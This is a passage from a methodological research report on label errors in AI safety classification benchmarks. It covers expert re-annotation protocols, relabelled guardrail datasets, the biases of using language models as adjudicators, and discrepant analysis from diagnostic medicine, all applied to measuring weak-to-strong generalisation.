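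Better guidelines may achieve less than this suggests. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier research in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. A new rule also creates a problem specific to weak-to-strong experiments if adjudicators write it after the dataset's annotators have finished, because none of the models has trained on labels that follow it. A student's failure to apply the rule does not necessarily mean that it failed to learn from its supervisor, and the strong ceiling may do no better.

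The opposing view is that disagreement often reflects real differences, which a single gold label hides. Leonardelli and colleagues looked at the tweets with 3–2 votes and found mostly rhetorical questions, general expressions of anger, and remarks whose target was unclear without more context. They concluded that the workers had understood these tweets differently and had not been careless. A model trained only on these tweets had an average F1 of 0.639, which fell to 0.505 when they replaced the labels with coin flips, so the labels contained real information. This does not prove that both sides were right, since a majority that is correct slightly more often than chance would have a similar effect.

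If both answers are legitimate, an override on the parent's prompt only moves the student from agreeing with some people to agreeing with others, so it matters who those people are. A student whose overrides consistently favour one group's view of harm may get the same PGR as one whose overrides favour no group. Only a test that records who gave each label can distinguish the two students.

A researcher can also grade models against the spread of annotators' labels, giving each answer a score equal to the share of annotators who chose it. If a share *s* of them chose "safe", an override from "unsafe" to "safe" changes the score by *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1. Here are three such overrides with invented votes:

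| Prompt | Annotators choosing "safe" | Change in score, majority label | Change in score, items with at least 80% agreement | Change in score, spread of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a frozen program | 95% | +1 | +1 | +0.90 |
| Reading a teenager's messages | 55% | +1 | Item dropped | +0.10 |
| Getting an aunt's bank PIN | 10% | −1 | −1 | −0.80 |

With two labels, this amounts to grading against the majority label and weighting each item by the majority's lead. A high-agreement subset is a cruder version that gives items above the threshold a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. Weighting by the lead has the advantage that no single vote can move an item in or out of the test, and an override on an evenly divided item has almost no effect.

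Slips affect the PGR less than the AUC. If people depart from their primary label equally often on every item, the effect cancels out of the PGR, as random errors in the evaluation labels do. Correcting the votes as Gordon and colleagues do therefore changes the PGR only if people slip more on some items than on others. They did in the toxicity data, where the slip rate was 0.176 on comments with nearly even votes and 0.122 on average, so the correction would give closely contested comments somewhat more weight.

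But the weights depend on how many people chose a label, not on whether they applied the guideline correctly. Suppose a prompt is clearly safe under the guideline, but its wording misleads half the annotators. A student that corrects its supervisor on this prompt gets no credit. If the wording misleads 70% of them, the student loses 0.4 of a point for the same correction. The votes on such a prompt can be identical to those on an ambiguous one, so someone who knows the guideline well has to reread the prompt carefully to tell which kind it is.

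## Expert re-annotation and its effect on model scores

A careful reader who knows the guideline can usually tell a misleading prompt from an ambiguous one, but seeing the old label or a model's answer can easily bias that reader toward accepting it. A good adjudication protocol guards against both sources of bias. Most published re-annotations follow only part of such a protocol, so their corrected scores deserve different amounts of trust.

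### An adjudication protocol

Researchers should settle on a labeling guideline before re-annotation begins, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an old label is wrong or follows a different rule. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) lists prompts that two moderation datasets label "non-harmful", including a request for bikini wallpapers and one for a love story in which the girl dies. Models trained on a third dataset labeled all of them harmful, which the paper describes as reasonable. Whether either label is an error depends on the guideline. In *PolyGuard* (2025), GPT-4o labels the same prompts under two moderation guidelines, which gives two sets of evaluation labels.

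A correction can depend on the choice of rule. *CourtGuard* changes the label of an answer about treating diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs from "safe" to "unsafe", citing a ban on false information in a safety policy from the industry group MLCommons. That is a fair reading of the policy, but the original annotators may have followed a different policy. For a weak-to-strong experiment, the guideline behind the dataset's own labels is normally best, since the supervisor and the ceiling model learned from those labels.

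The second step is to hide the old label and every model's answer from the adjudicator. An adjudicator who sees a proposed answer only has to decide whether it is acceptable. On an ambiguous item either answer is acceptable, so the adjudicator will confirm whichever one is shown. *CourtGuard* describes a legal expert who read the system's reasoning and verdicts on 33 privacy and copyright cases and agreed with 93.9% of them. This is evidence that the reasoning was acceptable, but the expert might have reached different verdicts without seeing it.

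*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), which re-examines tests for unsupported statements in AI-written text, goes further in the wrong direction because it can make a model's answer part of the standard for grading that same model. Its two adjudicators saw the original label and the reasons given by two language models. If the adjudicators could not agree, the label was decided by majority, with the original label, each model and each adjudicator counting as one vote. When there are only two possible labels, the adjudicators' votes cancel out, so two models that agree always outvote the original label.

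Next, at least two adjudicators should judge each item independently and write down their reasons. This prevents one person's mistake from deciding the label and shows how often careful readers disagree before they influence each other. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), three experts independently labelled claims found in hate speech, and a fourth person reviewed their disagreements. The fourth had not taken part in an earlier round that used a language model, and annotators saw each claim only once, so they could not repeat a remembered answer.

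The adjudicators then compare their reasons and try to reconcile their labels. Discussion helps them see when they disagree only because someone missed a detail. But it can also favour the more senior or more stubborn person, so the first judgments should stay on record.

Adjudicators need to be able to answer that either label is defensible. If they have to choose one, a dispute between two sound readings ends when somebody gives way, and the gold set will look more certain than it is. Adjudicators who give this answer should have to explain how the guideline supports each label, so that they don't use it for every difficult item.

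### A blind recheck of 640 items

Omer Nahum and colleagues followed much of this protocol in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, discussed earlier for its fine-tuned models that seemed to have learned label errors. The task was to judge whether one text agrees with another, which is not a safety task. The researchers took 160 items from each of four datasets covering news summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases.

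GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 labelled all 640 items under four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. If the average favoured a different label from the original, the item went to two experts, both co-authors on the paper. The experts saw the items in random order, without the original labels or the models' answers, and scored them independently. They judged 222 items, although the disagreement rates reported for the four datasets work out to only 182.

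The experts initially agreed on 75.7% of the items. After discussion they agreed on 93.2%, and their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.85. In 69.3% of the changes, an expert switched from "consistent" to "inconsistent", which suggests that the other expert had spotted a contradiction the first had missed. Such contradictions can be small. In one item whose original label was wrong, the source mentions a man's "twin Charles" and the paraphrase has "twin father Charles".

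About 15 items remained in dispute. Nahum and colleagues suggest these disputes may reflect legitimate variation rather than clear errors, but their final labels are still binary.

| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the experts judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| News summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Fact verification (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

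These rates amount to about 84 wrong labels, or 13% of the 640. The experts therefore upheld the original label in slightly more than half of the disputes.

Nahum and colleagues also paid crowd workers to label 400 of the items, with three workers per item. The workers had passed only basic checks and had no special training, and their agreement was barely better than chance. Of the items that all three called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and final labels, so adding more workers does not help much if they read carelessly.

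### Why fine-tuned models did not gain

Correcting the labels changed the models' accuracy as follows:

| Model | Training for this task | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None, only a prompt | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | None, only a prompt | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| PaLM 2 | None, only a prompt | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B (v0.3) | None, only a prompt | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | None, only a prompt | 0.52 | 0.55 |
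| DeBERTa, already trained on language inference | Fine-tuned on original labels | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| DeBERTa | Fine-tuned on original labels | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The formula *a* = *m* + *e*(2*r* − 1) converts these changes into *r*, the share of mislabelled items that each model gets right. With a label error rate of *e* = 0.13, GPT-4 got about 88% of these items right, the first DeBERTa model about half, and the second about 39%.

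This matters for weak-to-strong experiments because the strong ceiling is also fine-tuned on the original labels. If a safety ceiling behaves like the DeBERTa models, correcting the labels will leave its score about the same or lower it. A student that had avoided more of the errors would score higher, and its PGR would rise. But GPT-4 is a poor stand-in for the student, which may have learned some of the same errors from its supervisor.

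The contrast between the two kinds of model has other possible causes. GPT-4 helped choose which labels the experts would recheck, so the corrections could move labels only towards the answers that it and PaLM 2 favoured. Errors that these two models shared with the original annotators stayed in the test. Rechecking only disputed items biases the test in this way and raises GPT-4's apparent gain. Mistral and Llama 3, which had no part in the selection, gained only six and three points, though they are also weaker models.

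The experts may also have rejected unwritten conventions that the fine-tuned models had learned, even where those conventions were reasonable. Or, as the paper suggests, the models may have learned only how common each label was, and not which items the annotators tended to get wrong. On the mislabelled items, 58% of the corrected labels are "consistent", but the weaker DeBERTa model gave that answer on only 36%, about the same rate as on the other items. If it had guessed "consistent" at random at that rate, it would have been right on about 48% of the mislabelled items, and its overall accuracy would have fallen by less than a point. Its estimated accuracy on those items was 39%, which suggests that it had also learned some of the errors, but the difference is only about eight items.

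### Rereading every item

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) avoided the selection problem by rereading every item. The task is to translate English sentences into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every dog has an owner". Two reviewers trained in logic checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. Each reviewed half of the items and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether the original formula was correct on 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, and discussed these until they agreed.

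The expert re-annotators found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items, even though MALLS's creators had declared its test set human-checked. They also marked 17.8% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items as ambiguous, meaning the sentence had several defensible translations that were not equivalent. Some ambiguous items also had a wrong formula, because the dataset's formula matched none of the defensible readings.

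The study included a control set of 213 items that instructors had already validated with an automatic tool. The reviewers found no wrong formulas in it. Reviewers who were too eager to find fault would probably have rejected some, so the high error rates elsewhere are more credible. A safety adjudication could include a similar batch of clear-cut prompts.

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
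|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

The models gained 11 to 23 points after expert re-annotation. On FOLIO, Gemma's lead over Qwen grew from 3.4 points to 15.7, so bad labels had hidden most of the difference between them. When Brunello and colleagues scored only the unambiguous FOLIO items, Gemma reached 82.7%.

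These gains cannot be used to predict how much correcting safety labels would raise scores. With only two labels, a model can earn a point by making the same mistake as the annotator. This rarely happens when the answer is a whole formula, so a wrong reference formula lowers the scores of accurate models and does little to raise those of inaccurate ones. In the corrected test, Brunello and colleagues also gave the models a corrected list of symbols to use, which may account for part of the gain. The researchers only prompted the three models, so the results cannot show how a ceiling model fine-tuned on the faulty labels would have scored.

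### Relabelled safety datasets

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 items from nine safety datasets, including BeaverTails and S-Eval, for GuardZoo, a test of models that screen conversations for harmful content. They first merged the datasets' categories into 15 kinds of harm. Three language models from different companies, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, then labelled every item. If all three agreed on whether an item was unsafe and on which categories applied, their answer became the final label. This settled 20,133 items, and human annotators settled the other 12,327.

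The human annotation was careful. The annotators had passed an exam after training and trial runs, and they worked from written definitions and standard examples. The researchers reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations, and daily checks of random samples followed. Mo and colleagues call GuardZoo human-annotated, but 62% of its labels came from models alone, and the paper describes no human check of those. Agreement among three companies' models is better evidence than one model's label, but all three may be overcautious about the same topics. The annotators also had to assign a final label to every disputed item, so the test set does not mark ambiguous ones.

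Fine-tuning on GuardZoo labels greatly improved the safe-or-unsafe accuracy of existing screening models. Nine models scored between 45% and 77% without it, while the eight that Mo and colleagues fine-tuned all scored between 87% and 89%. After fine-tuning, the versions of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters were only 1.6 points apart, or about 80 items in a test of roughly 5,160. If these were the supervisor and the ceiling in a weak-to-strong experiment, one extra point for the student would change the PGR by about 0.6. With a gap that narrow, a small number of label errors that favour the ceiling could determine the result.

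Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a much lower correction rate in *ATBench*, a set of 1,000 records of AI agents using software tools over several steps. Five of the researchers audited the whole set. Two reviewed each record and its labels independently, and a third resolved disagreements. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on five records, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe.

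The rate is low partly because of how Li, Luo and colleagues made the data. A model planned each record to have a safe or unsafe outcome, and another screening step removed records that did not fit their labels. Ordinary safety data has no such intended answer. The reviewers also checked existing labels instead of choosing their own, which makes it easier to leave a doubtful label unchanged.

For unsafe records, reviewers also checked the labels for what kind of mistake the agent had made, and they changed 67 of 497 (13%). In a separate study, three people independently labelled 50 of the unsafe records from scratch, and their answers differed from the audited labels 33% of the time. Many of these differences may be due to ambiguity, because the 14 categories are close in meaning and annotators had to choose just one. Even so, an audit that changes few labels does not show that new annotators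 would choose the same ones. Li, Luo and colleagues did not report a similar relabelling from scratch for the safe-or-unsafe verdicts, so five changes in 1,000 is not a reliable estimate of the error rate in those verdicts.

*Protect* describes the largest relabelling effort of these studies, with the least human checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed 48,218 texts labelled for toxicity, sexism, privacy violations or attempts to manipulate a model, and proposed changing 10,079 of the labels (20.9%). Of these changes, 9,738 were from "failed" to "passed". The researchers explain that many of the original labels came from keywords, so an excess of false alarms is plausible. But they checked only samples of the changes and don't report what share they accepted. A teacher model that was simply more lenient would produce the same pattern.

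Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, asked a question closer to the one about overrides. They took 3,107 cases in which an intermediate version of their screening model had disagreed with the evaluation label, and judged each against their own written policy:

| Source of the disagreement | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model was wrong | 66.6% |
| The evaluation label was wrong | 19.4% |
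| The dataset followed a different policy | 18.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some cases had two causes. About a third of the model's apparent mistakes were not clearly model errors, and a difference in policy was almost as common a cause as a wrong label. Separating these two causes is good practice, but Lenin and colleagues do not describe a blind procedure, and they had an interest in the result. The figures also do not give the error rate of the test sets, because nobody reread the items on which the model and the label agreed.

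### How independent the new labels are

For grading a strong student, it matters how much influence the student, the ceiling or their close relatives had on the new labels. The procedures differ a good deal in this respect:

| Study | Items people reread | What those people worked from | Link to the models graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* | 222 of 640 | The item alone | GPT-4 and PaLM 2 helped choose the items |
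| Brunello and colleagues | All 375 | The item and its existing formula | No graded model chose the items |
| Mo and colleagues | 12,327 of 32,460 | The conversation, definitions and examples | Many graded models trained on labels from the same process |
| Li, Luo and colleagues | All 1,000 | The record and its labels | Models produced and screened the original labels |
| *Protect* | Samples | The teacher's proposed changes | The main graded model trained on the teacher's labels |

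*Protect* shows why leaving the adjudicating model out of the comparison is not enough. The researchers did not grade Gemini 2.5 Pro because it had served as the teacher, but they trained their own model on Gemini's labels and graded it on test items that Gemini had also relabelled. Their model scored 97.2% at detecting attempts to manipulate a model, compared with 85.5% for GPT-4.1, which was not trained on those labels. The lead may reflect both real skill and familiarity with Gemini's particular labelling standard.

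A strong ceiling also gains an advantage by learning the annotators' labeling patterns, and re-annotation removes this advantage only if the new test labels come from a different source than the training labels. If researchers relabel both the training and test sets with one language model, then train a supervisor and a ceiling on the new data, the ceiling can learn that model's patterns instead, and the measured PGR may still be too low. It is safer to keep the original training labels and have people adjudicate only the test set.

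In these safety studies, careful rereading changed from 0.5% to about 20% of labels, depending on the dataset and the procedure. None of the studies compares a weak supervisor, a student and a ceiling on the same items before and after relabelling, so they don't show how relabelling affects the PGR.

### Language models as adjudicators

The main argument for using a language model as the adjudicator is cost. Nahum and colleagues estimate that model labels are 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than human ones. Fatigue also doesn't affect models, and they can generate a reason for every verdict.

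In the same study, however, the ensemble would have been a poor replacement for the experts. By the reported rates, the experts sided with it in about 84 disputes and with the original label in about 98, so accepting all of its answers would have introduced more errors than it fixed. It did better when it was confident, and more than two thirds of the original labels it disputed with over 95% confidence were wrong. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would very likely do better on factual consistency. Safety prompts can be harder to settle because the difficulty is often in deciding what the guideline implies rather than in understanding the text.

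More recent comparisons still find large differences between models and people. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human label on 13.6% of 7,838 texts. The model labelled 748 texts hateful that people had not, and only 270 texts not hateful that people had labelled hateful. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but the model leans so strongly towards "hateful" that using its verdicts would favour any student that also flags more texts.

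A model may also miss errors that a person would notice. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), model judges missed almost all the label errors that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are difficult for image classifiers. The best model's accuracy changed by only 0.4 points when the researchers also accepted the judges' corrections. Image labels are a different problem from safety labels, but the result suggests caution in relying on model judges for items that are hard for models.

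Agreement between models is weak evidence that a label is correct. On the disputed factual consistency items, GPT-4's answers to four versions of the prompt agreed more closely than the two experts did before their discussion (0.57 compared with 0.49), but answers from one model are not independent opinions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that on contested tasks such as hate speech detection, the higher agreement among language models can hide disagreement among people that ought to count. Combining labels from several models could therefore make the label for an ambiguous prompt look certain.

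*ExpGuard* (2026) describes a test of 2,275 financial, medical and legal items. Several models labelled the items by majority vote, and domain experts then checked the labels. The paper reports very high agreement between the experts and the models. This is stronger evidence of the models' accuracy if the experts judged each item before seeing its label, because an expert who checks a plausible label may accept it for the same reasons as any other adjudicator.

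Models are more clearly useful for deciding which items people should review. In *When Hate Meets Facts*, 73 claims needed a further judgment when people did all the labelling, and 53 of these also needed one when a language model took part. Disagreement between a person and a model therefore identified many of the claims that divided the experts, though the two procedures shared one annotator. Brunello and colleagues found that their reviewers could bring FOLIO to 90% accuracy by reading about 20% of the items if a model selected them, but would have to read over 76% without the model. The remaining errors are ones the model did not flag, so this method is better for cleaning a large training set than for building a small gold set.

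Brunello and colleagues also gave the model a third verdict besides "correct" and "incorrect", so that it would not have to choose between legitimate readings. But the model was meant to use this verdict both when a sentence was ambiguous and when the model was unsure. A gold set needs to separate these cases, because an item that confuses the adjudicator may still have a right answer.

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a language model can reasonably serve as an additional adjudicator if it comes from a different family than the supervisor and the student, and if people make the final decision. It should read the item and the guideline without seeing the other answers. If it disagrees with the human adjudicators, they can review the item again. Before giving it more authority, researchers would have to compare its verdicts with blind human verdicts on a random sample of the test set, counting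 errors towards "safe" and towards "unsafe" separately.

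## The bias from rechecking only disputed items

A researcher may save reviewers time by having them recheck only the safety test items where the student disagrees with the evaluation label. These include every correct answer that was marked wrong. But this method biases the student's score upward, because rechecking can add points but can't remove the ones the student got by matching a wrong label.

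### Why the score can only rise

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 10% are mislabelled, and the student is truly right on 80%. If the student's mistakes have nothing to do with the label errors, the items divide as follows:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 720 | 80 |
| Student wrong | 180 | 20 |

The student matches the label on 740 items, so its measured score is 74%. In 20 of those matches, the student and the label are both wrong. The other 260 items are disputed and go to the adjudicators.

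Adjudicators who make no mistakes will find the 80 label errors among the 260 disputed items. The student's score rises to 820, or 82%, which is two points too high because nobody rechecked the 20 shared errors.

Bad adjudication raises the score even more. If the adjudicators settle each dispute by tossing a coin, the student wins about 130 of the 260 and scores 87%. More generally, adjudicators who get a share *u* of the disputes wrong will accept 80(1 − *u*) of the student's corrections and 180*u* of its mistakes, so

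$$\text{rechecked score} = 740 + 80(1-u) + 180u = 820 + 100u$$

If adjudicators settle 10% of the disputes wrongly, the student scores 83%. A large rise after such a recheck is poor evidence that the labels were bad, because careless adjudicators can also cause one.

Choosing a label for an ambiguous item is much like tossing a coin. If 60 of the disputed items are ambiguous and the adjudicators have to label each one, they might side with the student on half of them, and the student would gain 30 points without having corrected anything. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the model ensemble agreed with it, so their gold labels are open to the same bias.

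### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution, and they have argued about it since the 1990s. It became popular for evaluating DNA-based tests for infections such as chlamydia. The usual reference was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a specimen. Culture rarely gives a false positive, but it misses some infections. A better test will find some of these, but a comparison with culture counts them as false positives. Researchers therefore ran a third test, the resolver, on the specimens where the new test and culture disagreed, and used the results to correct the reference.

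A strong student graded against weak labels is in a similar position to the new test. According to *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998), researchers had used discrepant analysis since at least 1984, but nobody raised concerns about it until Alula Hadgu did in the *Lancet* in 1996.

The debate concerns sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, and specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative. McAdam (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis*, gives an example with 1,000 samples. The new test is positive on 155 of the 170 samples that are positive by the reference standard, and negative on 790 of the other 830, so its sensitivity is 91.2% and its specificity 95.2%. Retesting only the 40 apparent false positives raises these figures to 92.8% and 99.7%. McAdam then replaces the retest with a coin toss, which reclassifies 20 of the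 40 as true positives. By the same arithmetic, sensitivity is now 92.1% and specificity 97.5%, so both scores have improved without any new information about the samples.

Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, endorsed McAdam's conclusion. Alonzo and Pepe report that Hadgu, Miller, and Lipman and Astles had each shown that the estimates come out too high even when the resolver is perfect. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the Bias Associated with Use of Discrepant Analysis*, found that the bias is usually upward and that its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on how common the condition is. Sensitivity is especially affected when few specimens are positive. A safety test with few unsafe prompts would have the same weakness when it measures how many of them a student catches.

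### The case for discrepant analysis

In the example of 1,000 safety items, the rechecked score of 82% is closer to the truth than the original 74%. Defenders of discrepant analysis similarly argue that errors in the reference usually make a good new test look worse than it is, and that the upward bias from rechecking only disputed items may partly offset this.

Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, compared the bias from discrepant analysis with the bias from using culture alone, under conditions typical of chlamydia testing. They concluded that discrepant analysis biases specificity only slightly, and generally less than culture alone does. They were less positive about sensitivity, where the result depends critically on whether culture ever gives a false positive. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected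 even the claim about specificity, using a published example in which the estimates of sensitivity and specificity were both much too high. Hadgu also objected on principle to letting a new test help decide who has the disease.

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) take a position between these two in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*. The resolved estimates are always at least as high as the originals, but either set may be closer to the truth.

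A perfect recheck of the disputed items brings a student's measured accuracy closer to its true accuracy only if the student is right on more than two thirds of the mislabelled items. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong and the student is right on a share *r* of those items, its score is too low by *e*(2*r* − 1) before the recheck, by the correction formula given earlier, and too high by *e*(1 − *r*) afterwards. The student in the example is right on 80% of the mislabelled items. If it were right on only 40%, its measured score would be 82%, and a perfect recheck would raise that to 86%, further from the true 80%. GPT-4 would meet the condition and the two fine-tuned models would not, according to the estimates from the factual consistency test. A researcher cannot tell from the disputed items alone whether a student meets it.

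The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews diagnostic tests before they go on sale, sided with the critics in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The guidance is not binding. It includes a worked example with 220 people, in which the new test and an imperfect older one disagree on nine. A perfect resolver sides with the new test on eight of the nine. But the two tests are also wrong together on 7 of the 211 people on whom they agree. The counts give these results for the new test:

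| | Against the older test | After resolving the disputes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Overall | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |

Rechecking the disputes made the sensitivity and the overall score less accurate, though the specificity came slightly closer to its true value. The FDA calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution", and notes that settling the disputes by coin flip would also raise the apparent agreement. It knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disputes alone, even with a perfect resolver. An unbiased estimate also requires checking at least some of the results on which the two tests agree.

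Data from real patients show how much those agreed results can matter. Alonzo and Pepe reanalysed a study of 324 people at two clinics in China and Taiwan, where researchers had tested every specimen with a new chlamydia test, with culture and with PCR, a DNA-based method. Against culture, the new test had a sensitivity of 87.0%. Using PCR to settle the ten disputes raised that to 92.3%. Alonzo and Pepe then counted anyone with a positive culture or a positive PCR as infected, regardless of the new test's result. By that standard the sensitivity was 82.8%, even though PCR was positive for only 2 of the 294 people who had tested negative on both the new test and culture. If PCR had been positive for 9 of them, or about 3%, the sensitivity would have been 66.7%.

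### Retesting without reclassifying

Some medical studies still use retests to revise their results. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* reports a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96% for one of its two target bacteria, and 100% for both after retesting. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that after resolution testing of 62 disputed results, the share of positive results that the new test matched "improved to 95.3%". *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes an investigation of its disputed results but leaves the scores unchanged.

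In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026) give the reasons for leaving them unchanged. They compared a new test for 22 respiratory viruses and bacteria with an established one, using separate laboratories that could not see each other's results. The two tests disagreed on 86 results. A fifth laboratory, which also could not see the earlier results, retested those specimens with a third product, which matched the new test on 55 and the established one on 31.

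That result favoured the new test, whose manufacturer had funded the study, but Tai and colleagues did not reclassify any specimens. They did not treat the third product as a reference standard because they had used it only on disputed specimens and it can miss positives too. The specimens had also been stored longer by the time of the retest.

Reclassifying the disputed specimens would have raised the new test's positive agreement for rhinoviruses and enteroviruses from 91.5% to 98.3%. The new test matched 172 of the established test's 188 positives. The third product found the virus in only 3 of the 16 that the new test missed, and in 2 of the 5 specimens that only the new test had called positive. Changing the reference to match the third product's results would have left 177 positives, of which the new test found 174.

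A researcher who has already adjudicated a student's disputes can do the same, reporting how many the adjudicators decided for and against the student and leaving the score unchanged.

### Three models and one set of disputes

The PGR compares three models, so a recheck that favours one of them distorts it. In the example, let the supervisor be truly right on 700 items and the ceiling on 900, and assume that all three models make their mistakes independently of each other and of the label errors. The true PGR is 0.50, and the flawed labels also give 0.50, because random label errors cancel. Rechecking the student's 260 disputes spoils this:

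| Method of grading | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 700 | 800 | 900 | 0.50 |
| Original evaluation labels | 660 | 740 | 820 | 0.50 |
| Student's disputes rechecked perfectly, all three models regraded | 692 | 820 | 884 | 0.67 |
| Student's disputes rechecked perfectly, only the student regraded | 660 | 820 | 820 | 1.00 |
| Student's disputes settled by coin toss, all three models regraded | 640 | 870 | 780 | 1.64 |

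After a perfect recheck, 20 wrong labels remain, and the student matches all of them. The ceiling answers 18 of those items correctly but is marked wrong on each. If the researcher updates only the student's score, the student appears to have recovered the whole gap. If coin tosses decide the rechecked labels instead, the student appears to outperform the ceiling.

Real models share many mistakes, which usually makes the distortion smaller. If the supervisor and the ceiling were also wrong on all 20 remaining items, each model would gain the same 20 points and the PGR would be correct. But a researcher could only find that out by checking items the student didn't dispute.

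### Checking some of the agreed items

The remedy is to check items from every group, including those where the models and the label agree, and to weight the results by group size. Two groups are enough to measure the student's accuracy alone. The researcher rechecks all 260 disputed items and a random 200 of the 740 agreed ones, mixed so that the adjudicators cannot tell which are which.

Suppose the adjudicators find 5 wrong labels among the 200 sampled agreed items. Each sampled item represents 740/200, or 3.7, agreed items, so the estimate is 18.5 shared errors among all 740. Subtracting them from the rechecked score of 820 gives an accuracy of 80.2%, close to the true 80%. The Wilson method, which Tai and colleagues also use because it works well for small counts, gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 42 shared errors, which corresponds to a student accuracy between 77.8% and 81.2%. The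 sample covers more than a quarter of the agreed items, and correcting for this narrows the interval to about 9 to 38 errors.

Hawkins and colleagues worked out the estimates and standard errors for this kind of design. In their invented example, 3,000 specimens fall into four groups by their results on a new test and an imperfect reference, and a perfect resolver checks 200 from each group. The weighted estimate of the new test's sensitivity is 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. The raw comparison with the reference gives 90%, and by the same counts, resolving only the disputes would give 98.6%. A simple random sample would need about 1,450 checked specimens to reach the same precision, compared with 800 here.

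Most labels in the agreed group are right, so even a low rate of adjudicator mistakes can greatly inflate the error estimate. If adjudicators wrongly reject 2% of correct labels, they would add about 4 false errors to the 5 real ones in the sample, almost doubling the estimate. It is therefore especially important that two adjudicators judge every sampled item. Rechecking only the labels that one adjudicator rejected would again be one-sided, this time in favour of the original labels.

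### Grouping items by all three models

For the PGR, a researcher can group the items by which of the three models match the evaluation label. That makes eight groups. In the example, they contain these numbers of items and wrong labels, rounded to whole items:

| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Items | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | Matches | 454 | 1 |
| Matches | Matches | Differs | 56 | 5 |
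| Matches | Differs | Matches | 116 | 2 |
| Matches | Differs | Differs | 34 | 22 |
| Differs | Matches | Matches | 196 | 1 |
| Differs | Matches | Differs | 34 | 13 |
| Differs | Differs | Matches | 54 | 6 |
| Differs | Differs | Differs | 56 | 50 |

In a real test, the researcher would know the sizes of the groups but not the numbers of wrong labels, which the adjudicators have to estimate from samples. For each group *g*, let *N* be the number of items and *d* the share of sampled labels that are right minus the share that are wrong. Ambiguous items count towards neither share. Let *s*, *w* and *c* be 1 if the student, supervisor and ceiling respectively match the label in that group, and 0 if they do not. Then

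$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\sum_g N_g\,(s_g-w_g)\,d_g}{\sum_g N_g\,(c_g-w_g)\,d_g}$$

Wrong labels count negatively in *d* because they give the point to the model that is wrong. With the numbers in the table, the sums are 100 and 200, and the PGR is 0.50.

Items on which all three models give the same answer cancel out of this formula, whether or not the label is right, so only the other 490 items affect the PGR. A perfect recheck of those 490 would give the right PGR without anyone checking the rest. Choosing items because the *models* disagree with each other therefore doesn't cause the bias, but choosing them because the student disagrees with the *label* does. If adjudicators settled all 490 by coin toss, each model would be marked right on half of them on average, and no model would gain an advantage.

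The FDA's example works the same way. The new test was right in eight of the nine disputes and the older test in one, so the new test got seven more people right overall. But the totals, 212 and 205, also depend on the agreed results.

A researcher should still sample the two groups in which the models are unanimous. Without them, the researcher cannot estimate each model's accuracy, the overall rate of label errors, or the PGR on balanced accuracy, which depends on how many items are truly safe and truly unsafe. The group in which all the models agree with the label also helps check the adjudicators. If they reject many labels there, they may be applying a different guideline from the original annotators. It also makes sense to divide each group by whether the label is "safe" or "unsafe", in case most label errors are in one direction.

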